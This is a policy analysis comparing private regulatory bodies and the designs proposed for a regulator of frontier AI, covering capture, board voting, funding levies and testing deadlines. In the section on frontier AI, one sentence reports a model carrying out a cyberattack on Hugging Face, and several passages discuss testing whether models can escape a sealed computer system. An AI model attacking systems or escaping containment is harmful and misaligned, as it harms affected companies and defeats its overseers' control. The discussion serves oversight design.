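In five of the six cases the agency can write a rule itself, but it seldom does. When JTC 21's standards were late, the Commission could have replaced them but said it had no plans to. An agency that lacks the staff to draft a competing text can make little use of this power, although a private body may work harder because the power exists.

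FINRA, FASB and NERC have compulsory funding and permanent staff, so they can keep operating through a dispute with a large company. The other three depend heavily on volunteers, whose employers decide how much time they can spend on committee work.

### What the agencies learned

An agency that follows advice hasn't necessarily learned anything from it. Its officials may have already agreed, or had no way to object. If they changed a proposal after hearing from outsiders and explained why, that is better evidence of learning.

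In 2022 HHS proposed to require a 2017 edition of HL7's instructions for building claims attachments. Comments on the proposal led officials to examine the later revisions and consult the organisation that maintains the standard. They concluded that a 2022 edition only refined the existing content and worked better with the X12 messages HHS was adopting, so HHS switched to that edition. The change was small, but without the advice HHS would have made an outdated edition compulsory for the whole industry.

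More importantly, the SEC learned from the day-trading proposal that many brokers could already measure each customer's risk in real time. Brokers also wanted looser trading limits, but FINRA inspects them and could check what their systems did.

The evidence from Medicare is less direct. Chan and Dickstein inferred that the fee committee passes on useful knowledge because private insurers tend to follow the prices it influences, even though they are free to set others.

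Research on drug regulation comes closer to measuring what experts add when they meet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, used transcripts of FDA panels from 2007 to 2020 to estimate how members' beliefs changed as company representatives and FDA staff answered their questions. When they simulated meetings with half the question time or none, the panels' recommendations were generally much less accurate. Members thus learned a good deal from the questioning that was not in the papers they had received beforehand.

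Canen and Iaryczower estimated that seven of the 15 committees they studied had a better than 80% chance of making the right recommendation, while four had less than a 50% chance. Members of those four cared much more about avoiding one kind of mistake, such as rejecting a good drug, than about avoiding the opposite one. This was a bigger problem than poor information, so greater expertise would not have helped them much. The estimates depend on a model of how members think, not on later records of which drugs harmed patients, so they are better for comparing committees than for grading any one of them.

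### Whether private bodies are faster

Supporters of private regulation often say it is quicker than government. The dates are easier to interpret if the time a private body spent drafting is counted separately from the time the agency took to decide.

| Rule | Private drafting | Agency's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Day trading (FINRA) | 14 months | 3½ months |
| Inverters (NERC) | 13 months from FERC's order | 8 months |
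| First winter standards (NERC) | About 2 years, after 8 years with no binding rule in progress | 2 to 5 months |
| First AI Act standard (JTC 21) | 38 months | Still to come in October 2026 |
| Claims attachments (X12 and HL7) | Up to 17 years | Almost 13 years |
| Stock options (FASB) | 20 years | None needed |

The speed of private drafting varied widely, even within one organisation. FASB spent 20 years on stock options but changed its fair-value rules within three weeks of a hearing at which Congress threatened to act. NERC drafted its data-centre standards in eight months, under a year-end deadline from FERC.

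JTC 21 had a deadline too, but missing it only gave the companies on the committee more time before the high-risk duties applied. If FERC has ordered a standard, NERC's trustees can finish it without the industry's approval. A deadline seems to work best when someone else can finish the work if the original group doesn't. Deadlines can also produce worse rules, as the rushed vote on fair value suggests.

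The agencies also faced deadlines, but the consequences of missing them differed. The SEC must act in time to stop a FINRA proposal, whereas HHS missed two deadlines for claims attachments without any such consequence. The Affordable Care Act allowed HHS to issue an interim final rule, which can bind companies before officials have dealt with public comments. HHS instead published an ordinary proposal in December 2022, then had to correct mistakes in the text and give the public another 30 days to comment.

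The law slows updates to health data standards. Section 1172, which the Social Security Administration reproduces, requires the same consultations for modifying a standard as for adopting a new one. This may be one reason version 5010 has lasted so long.

No agency wrote any of these rules alone, so the dates can't show how long a government would have taken. The nearest comparison is in Europe, where the code of practice took less than a third as long as JTC 21's first standard. The code was easier to write, but its process also had more government control and no vote by the participants. Private bodies can be fast, but these cases don't support the claim that they usually are.

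### Four routes to capture

People who want to influence a committee's advice can choose its members, control its agenda, supply its data or delay its work.

The choice of members is easiest to check where the law makes their names public. NCVHS's public roster showed that the health department had replaced the entire committee, although this increased the government's influence, not the industry's. NCVHS's minutes also show that in April 2026 an official asked each member about conflicts of interest and nobody disclosed any. JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory had to search LinkedIn to identify them.

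Even a public list can leave out a member's interests. FDA drug panels normally include one representative of patients and one of consumers. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, identified the advocacy groups these representatives worked for and searched the groups' annual reports and websites for donors. They covered 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of the two representatives was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, at least one was active in a group that had received money from the company whose drug was under review.

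Representatives often did not mention these groups at the meeting. The FDA may have known about them, but the part of its disclosure form that covers such ties has the vague title "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed anyone's vote, but their findings show that a consumer representative is not necessarily independent of the industry.

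NASD is the clearest case of control over an agenda, because a committee made up largely of market makers set aside the issue of the missing odd-eighth quotes. The practice became known only when two academics studied public price data.

Officials can control an agenda by not calling a meeting. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reported that FDA drug panels met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* counted 41 days of meetings across all FDA committees in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Another federal committee, on health technology, stopped meeting for a year without a public explanation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal health IT committee to resume after yearlong hiatus*. Outsiders can only guess why meetings were cancelled, even when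 a public calendar lets them count how many took place.

Medicare's fee committee has influence through the data it supplies. The Government Accountability Office's *Medicare Physician Payment Rates* (2015) found weaknesses in the committee's methods that could make its recommendations inaccurate. The median survey for 2015 had 52 responses and a response rate of 2.2%, according to a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Wreck the RUC*. Of the 231 surveys, 23 had fewer than 30 respondents. Medicare officials had no way to verify the figures, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Government overly reliant on AMA for determining Medicare reimbursement, investigation finds*.

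The auditors found that the committee's surveys had small samples, but this didn't establish that its prices were biased, because a small sample makes an estimate unreliable but not necessarily too high. Chan and Dickstein measured the bias by analyzing the committee's own records.

Delay benefits whoever would have to pay for a new rule, but it is evidence of capture only if they helped cause it. NERC's voluntary guideline let power plant owners put off winter protection, and investigators saw the result after the freezes of 2018 and 2021. In other cases, NERC's published ballots show who resisted, as when voters rejected three drafts of the substation standard. The claims attachments rule also took a long time, but the industry wanted it and the department held it up.

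Outsiders, auditors or accidents revealed most of these problems. The Commission did better with JTC 21 because its officials followed the drafting and could see that the international standard that American technology companies favoured did not fit the AI Act.

### Members with ties to one company or several

The FDA records how each member of its advisory panels votes and requires members to report their interests, so researchers can measure how financial ties affect individual advisers. The panels are government committees rather than designated bodies, but their members face similar temptations.

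The main study is Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014). It covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011, and compares members who had ties to the *sponsor*, the company seeking approval, with members who had no ties to any affected company.

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members who had none | p-value |
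|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times as high | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times as high | 0.48 |
| Advisory board seat, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times as high | 0.005 |

The p-value is the probability that a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance if the ties had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, Pham-Kanter found a bias among members with ties only to the sponsor, but not among those who also had ties to competitors.

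Odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". Suppose a member without ties has a 60% chance of supporting the sponsor, or odds of 1.5. An exclusive tie would raise the odds to about 2.2 and the chance to 69%. A seat on the sponsor's advisory board would raise the chance to 88%. The 88% figure should be read with caution because it probably depends on relatively few people, as advisory boards were not among the six most common kinds of conflict listed in Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

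The difference may arise because a member who works for several rivals has less reason to favour one of them. It may also arise because several companies want to hire the best experts, who judge drugs more carefully whoever pays them.

Other studies found weaker effects. Public Citizen's researchers examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak relationship between some conflicts and votes. According to Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation, the researchers concluded that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval.

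Bias in individual votes may well not change a committee's decision. On the median committee, about 13% of members had a reported conflict, or between one and two people on a panel of 12. Even if all of them had exclusive ties to the sponsor, and each became nine percentage points more likely to vote "yes", the panel's "yes" count would rise by only about one-seventh of a vote on average. That would matter only in a very close vote. This reasoning doesn't apply to Medicare's fee committee, where specialty societies hold nearly all the seats.

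Excluding everyone with a conflict also has drawbacks. Cooper and Golec found that after Congress passed a law that effectively did this, the panels' average expertise fell sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found that members with industry ties were more likely to support a drug but were also more skilled. In their model, removing the ties changed votes only slightly. The evidence supports stricter rules for people with ties to a single affected company than for those who work with several.

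### The agency's own staff and resolve

These results might depend less on how a law designs the adviser than on whether the agency receiving the advice has capable staff and a firm purpose. An agency with both might write good rules with almost any committee advising it, and even the best committee might not keep a weak agency from writing bad ones.

High rates of agreement can't settle this. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's decisions matched 262 of 298 panel votes, or 88%, close to the rate at which Medicare agrees with its fee committee. They suggest that the panels may persuade the FDA, that they may correctly predict its decisions, or that the FDA may arrange for panels to have members who favour the decision it prefers. The FDA eventually approved 20 of the 60 drugs whose panels had last voted against them, usually without asking the panel again. Some of those approvals may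 have followed new evidence, since the median wait for approval after a negative vote was almost two years.

Cases in which the adviser's legal position stayed the same but the agency behaved differently are more informative. FERC had the same power over NERC in 2011 as in 2026. It ordered no winter standard after the 2011 outages, but it set a deadline for data-centre standards, and NERC met it. NASD rarely punished larger firms for refusing to honour their quotes until the SEC showed concern. The agency's resolve mattered in both cases.

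Other comparisons keep the agency the same, so its staff and resolve don't explain the differences. Medicare received all the fee committee's proposals, yet prices were higher when the specialties making a proposal had more in common with the committee. The Commission oversaw both JTC 21 and the code of practice, but JTC 21 took far longer. FERC's staff could see that the exception for frozen power plants was too vague, but FERC couldn't edit the text.

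How determined an agency is seems to have the most effect on whether and when it issues a rule. The adviser's membership and legal powers have more effect on what the rule says and who gains from it. They probably matter most where the agency's staff are weakest. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that the GAO audit found Medicare had no database showing when it last valued each service. An agency in that position can't easily correct a biased committee, even if its leaders are determined.

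### What six cases can show

These six bodies are well known because they had great influence, became models for others or failed in public, so they are not a random sample. The table may make private advisers look worse than they are, because a committee that quietly gave good advice for 50 years would have left much less to study. But it may also miss cases of capture that nobody has discovered.

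FINRA, FASB and NERC all have compulsory funding, permanent staff and an established agency above them, so we can't tell from these cases how much each feature contributed. Comparisons within one body are more reliable because fewer things change, but there is always some other change as well. By 2026, for example, FERC had also seen the consequences of the 2021 blackout.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. FASB spent 20 years on stock options, which shows that a private body with expert staff is not always quick. It takes much more evidence to show that a particular legal feature usually works.

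The best measurements come from medicine, but they are not experimental, and the estimates can change as researchers refine their methods. In an earlier version of their Medicare study, *Price-setting by Committee in Medicare*, Chan and Dickstein calculated that removing the committee's bias would move about $1.9 billion a year between services. Their 2018 version put the amount moving between specialties at $1.3 billion. The direction of such a bias is a better guide to other industries than its exact size.

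## What a law naming an adviser on frontier AI would have to settle

The July version of the FRONTIER Act names no private adviser, so a legislator who wanted one would have to write most of the clause from scratch. They could borrow some wording from the older statutes, but Congress wrote those for industries with many firms and fewer secrets.

### How frontier AI differs from the precedents

Having few members would, on balance, make a private adviser on frontier AI more dangerous, because a few companies can collude more easily than many. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, expects a private AI regulator to have perhaps a dozen members, whereas FINRA oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms. He concedes that a small membership concentrates power, but argues that officials can watch a dozen companies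 far more closely than thousands. He has also argued that some developer will always gain from strict enforcement against its rivals. But the Nasdaq dealers were rivals too, and for years they kept spreads wide because all of them profited.

Secrecy strengthens the case for an adviser, because much of what a regulator needs to know about training and testing is either a trade secret or practical knowledge that only the developers' staff have. But secrecy also makes the advice harder to check, and a failure inside a company may leave no public record like Nasdaq's price data. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides AI tools, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A regulator can't count on every developer to report such an event.

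Developers replace their models within months, which is a reason to name an adviser whose members work with the current ones. Such an adviser could still be slow to write rules, since NERC and Europe's JTC 21 both took years over difficult standards.

The need for security clearances favours a larger government role. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, points out that no FINRA inspection has ever produced a national security secret. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons will often produce such secrets. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be a prime target for spies.

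Experts on frontier AI are scarce. A private body can pay them more, but many of those worth hiring have ties to a developer. Britain's science minister, McDonald (2026), described one such conflict to a parliamentary committee. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research, when he accepted a role at Anthropic. In August officials agreed to let him stay as chair if he kept out of decisions that could benefit the company. He resigned four days after the Anthropic appointment became public. Stepping aside from some decisions can work at an agency that funds many kinds of research, but on a body that deals only with frontier AI, Clifford would have had to miss most of the agenda.

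### Thomas's design for a private regulator

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gave a fuller version of his plan on the legal website Lawfare in July:

- Every company with a model trained using 10²⁶ or more calculations must join. The supervising agency updates the threshold and can also name companies that have arranged their business to avoid it.
- Independent board members outnumber industry members by two or three. Developers elect the industry members, so no company has a permanent seat.
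- A new independent member needs majority support from the industry members and, separately, from the sitting independent ones. The agency can veto the choice.
- The agency can ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and can write its own if the response is inadequate. It must approve every rule that the body proposes.
- Companies that provide computing power pay for the body through a levy. The law sets a minimum and a maximum, as percentages of spending on computing.

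The deadline and fallback are the best part of the design, because they combine FERC's power to order a standard with the SEC's power to write a rule itself. Thomas expects developers to prefer drafting a rule themselves to having officials write it.

Two-sided approval is riskier. Thomas wants independent members whom the industry respects, but six of the ten industry members could reject every candidate known for strictness. They could also gain from leaving independent seats empty, since two vacancies would turn a 12–10 independent majority into a tie. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a departing member stay until a successor takes over.

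Thomas would build the supervising agency around CAISI's testing staff and separate it from NIST, which isn't a regulator. The move would also require a change of culture. The unit's page under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the unit as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research.

He also suggests that the President could start before Congress acts by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation. The agreement would protect the developers from antitrust claims. CAISI would approve the group's testing guidelines, and the government could then require its AI suppliers to follow them. The Standards Authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan would have neither this antitrust protection nor a requirement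 that a public body approve its guidelines.

### The Council on Foreign Relations article

Nguyen and colleagues are less willing to give one organisation so much responsibility. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi, one of the colleagues, was NIST's chief AI adviser. They would separate three jobs and fund each differently. Money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing equipment through an engineering group such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public service would test the models. For example, RAND, which does classified research, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

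Their other recommendations are more compatible with Thomas's plan:

- Developers should promise money and access to models, including unreleased ones, in the same multiyear agreement, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either.
- A small group with security clearances should use government intelligence to improve the tests, without letting the government write them.
- Assessors should certify a company's testing and monitoring procedures instead of one model's score on one day.
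- Allied governments and public interest groups should have reserved seats, and studies of effects on rights such as privacy should have protected funding.

The two plans conflict most over money. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is persuasive where a company can choose its assessor, but much less so for a compulsory levy like FASB's. They also don't identify a neutral source of funding. Taxpayer funding is the obvious option, but it would give Congress an annual vote on the budget.

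### Advice or draft rules, one body or several

A purely advisory body carries little constitutional risk and leaves every choice with officials, but it is of limited use to an agency that lacks the staff to turn advice into a rule. A body that drafts rules gives such an agency a finished text, but also sets the starting point for debate over the rule.

Congress could divide the work by subject. The private body would draft the technical part, such as how to test whether a model can escape from a sealed computer system, and the agency would decide how much risk is acceptable. Thomas would also let the body inspect developers and impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing. The Cato Institute would leave decisions that compel disclosure, impose sanctions or stop a release to an agency, or delay them until a prompt agency review. Cato's approach is safer in court, and it is fairer to a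 company whose direct competitors sit on the board that would otherwise punish it.

Rival bodies could try different methods, and a body that did poor work would be easier to replace. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market of this kind for IVOs. Thomas objects that officials can't tell whether a verifier's results are valid unless they develop and run their own tests, which duplicates the verifier's work. Cato suggests having one evaluator audit another, which would catch some errors with less work.

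With so few experts, it makes sense to have one body draft the rules and several organisations do the testing.

### Seats and votes

Suppose an AI body had ten industry members and 12 public ones, one more than FINRA has, and that all 22 voted.

A simple majority is 12 votes, so the industry members need two public votes to pass a rule that they all want. If three public members run research groups that depend on money from AI labs, and they side with industry, the rule passes 13–9 even if every other public member opposes it. Only one of the three would have to side with industry to defeat a strict rule, because an 11–11 tie normally defeats a proposal.

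A two-thirds rule would require 15 votes on the 22-member board. That makes it harder for industry to pass a weak rule, but it also lets any eight members block a strong one. A third option is to require a simple majority of the board that includes at least seven of the 12 public members.

| Votes required | Public votes industry needs | Further public votes it needs if three side with it | Industry votes needed to pass a rule that all 12 public members support |
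|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 of 22 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 of 22, including 7 public members | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The last option is best for safety rules because it protects against a weak rule even when three public members are unreliable, without giving the industry members a veto. It would not help pass a strict rule that those three opposed, since the other nine public members would still need three more votes.

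The definition of a public member therefore matters as much as the number of seats. FINRA's test covers business relationships. An AI law should also cover research grants, free computing, shares in developers and donations to the member's employer. The research on drug panels found that ties don't always decide how people vote, but three votes are enough to change the result here.

Reserved seats for allied governments could make other countries more willing to accept the body's tests, but those seats should probably not carry votes on binding American rules. Thomas would deny votes to foreign companies, partly because their staff could not get the clearances needed for sensitive tests.

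### Who pays

Developers could fund the body voluntarily, which is quick to arrange but lets the largest donor threaten to withdraw its funding. The Federation of American Scientists proposes funding its clearinghouse through an opt-in industry fee and having it choose each developer's auditor. This is better than letting developers choose their own auditors, but a company that expects a bad audit could decline to opt in.

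Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run a pooled fund, using published criteria for who counts as an independent assessor. The criteria include good internal security and a record of *red-teaming* (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The non-profit would act as an intermediary between the companies and the assessors, and would reduce the antitrust risk when competitors pool their money.

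Thomas's levy is more dependable because it is compulsory. A charge of 0.1% on $200 billion of computing would raise $200 million a year. Customers would bear part of the cost, including users of foreign and open models that run on American computers and, unless Congress exempted them, customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as weather forecasters. The levy would not make the funding entirely independent of developers, since Google both trains frontier models and sells computing. But Google could not withhold its payment after an unwelcome ruling, which is the most important protection.

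### Secret results and published advice

An adviser that sees only what developers choose to show it will give incomplete advice. The law could require developers to give the adviser access to records and unreleased models, or leave access to be settled by agreement. Required access produces better evidence, but engineers may speak more frankly about problems under an agreement.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), developers would voluntarily submit models for testing. CAISI could not publish what a company shared without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the company's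 related activities. These protections would strongly encourage companies to share information, but a developer that revealed a dangerous weakness could make it harder for anyone to require a repair. A law naming a real adviser to regulators would need a narrower promise, for example that officials will not fine a company for a fault it reports promptly and fixes.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of what a model can do. They warn that secrecy on national security grounds tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits. The supervising agency should also see the findings given to the developer, or it would learn less about a model than the company does.

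The body should publish its recommendations, each member's vote and any dissent, with dangerous details in a separate annex. Named votes might expose members to pressure from future employers, but researchers needed them to measure the effect of financial ties on drug panels. Openness also helps with antitrust law, which the law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies as the main legal constraint on self-regulation in AI. The article recommends transparent procedures and careful limits on the information that companies share.

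The law would also need to set a deadline for publication. CAISI used to publish reports on how safely some AI systems performed but stopped, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If the law required a public summary within, say, 60 days of each test, outsiders would at least know when one was missing.

### A testing rule with deadlines

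Unlike HIPAA, a law on frontier AI could set a deadline for each step, including the agency's answer. Suppose the supervising agency wants every developer, before its own staff use a new model, to test whether the model can escape from a sealed computer system. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agency publishes its request, its reasons and the questions that the rule must answer |
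| 60 | The private body publishes a draft and gives the agency the sensitive details separately |
| 90 | Public comment closes |
| 120 | The board votes and sends the agency the rule, the votes and any dissents |
| 165 | The agency approves, changes or rejects the rule and publishes its reasons |
| 195 | The rule takes effect |

This would be faster than even NERC's hurried work on data centres, but the request is narrow and the developers already run similar tests.

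If the body sends nothing by day 120, or sends a rule that lets each company define "escape" for itself, the agency has until day 180 to issue a temporary rule. That rule lasts a year, or until the agency approves a better one from the body. If developers complain that their draft was adequate, a court can check it against the list of questions from day 0. Thomas would also require the agency to justify its changes and would limit them to subjects the statute assigns to the body, so that officials could not use the process for other purposes.

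The law must also specify what happens if the agency misses the day-165 deadline. Treating the rule as approved, as securities law does with FINRA's proposed rules, would press officials to decide on time, but at an understaffed AI agency it would also let unchecked rules take effect. It would be better to let the rule lapse and require the agency to explain the delay to Congress and publish a new date within 30 days.

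By day 195 someone may have found a new way for models to escape. In April Thomas suggested that minor updates to tests could take effect immediately, with a period in which the agency could suspend them. His July design requires approval for every new rule, which is safer in court but slower. A compromise would put the aim and the pass mark in the rule and the test methods in a separate schedule, which the body could update on 14 days' notice unless the agency objected. The Supreme Court accepted a similar waiting period for the FCC's financial forecasts, though it hasn't ruled on one for technical tests.

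### An expiry date

In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy proposes that any compulsory private regulator for AI expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. To be renewed, the body would have to prove that it had improved security without becoming a cartel. H.R. 9363 would end CAISI's authority after five years, and the broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have ended it after three, as Roll Call reported.

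An expiry date gives Congress a reason to look at the evidence. It also lets a developer that dislikes the body try to block its renewal, which is usually much easier than getting a law repealed. FASB had trouble with hostile legislators even when its authority was permanent, and an approaching deadline would give such legislators more influence over every controversial rule.

Congress could instead let only the body's designation expire. After five years the agency would publish an outside review and either renew the designation or choose another organisation. The body would still have to perform well to keep its role, but developers would gain nothing from its failure because the safety rules and the levy would stay in force.

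### Experts inside the agency

Congress could avoid most of these choices by putting the experts in a public agency. Thomas admits that, in theory, Congress could let an agency hire outside ordinary government pay scales, charge fees to the industry, follow faster procedures and put industry experts on its technical committees. The agency would have no private board for companies to influence, and the private nondelegation doctrine wouldn't apply.

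Thomas objects that Congress would never agree to the salaries required. He puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and writes that Congress "does not write statutes allowing civil servants to earn $1 million". According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, federal pay scales stop at about $250,000.

H.R. 9363 partly supports Thomas. It would let CAISI hire at most 15 experts on special terms and cap their pay at the Vice President's salary, a little under $300,000. It would authorise $20 million a year, compared with the $10 million CAISI received in 2026, which ABC News reports is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered amendments to raise the sum to $100 million and remove the limit on experts, but withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

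He may have been counting on getting more later. The committee's Republican chairman wrote that funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments" (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the committee in July that CAISI could use more resources and that testers could easily earn more elsewhere. These statements don't appropriate any money, but they make it hard to argue that Congress would refuse it. However, nobody in these exchanges proposed salaries of $1 million.

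An agency may not need to pay that much. Kratsios wants experts to serve "tours of duty", and some people will accept lower pay for a year or two of unusual access and public service. They may also hope to return to a developer, so an agency would need permanent staff as well. FINRA's average of about $260,000 per employee is also far below $1 million. Congress has exempted agencies from some of the usual limits before. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges them fees and sets its own pay scale.

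The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a middle course, a federally funded research centre, which would work for the government but hire outside the civil service. It could compete for staff while staying independent of commercial interests. It would still depend on government money, and an agency would have to turn its findings into rules.

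Political control is a better argument against the public option than pay is. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and by November the unit still had no permanent head. A private board could keep its members through such a period, but the agency judging its drafts would be in the same disorder, and a dozen developers would soon notice that nobody at the agency could tell a good test from a bad one. Congress therefore needs to pay for more than 15 public experts under either plan.
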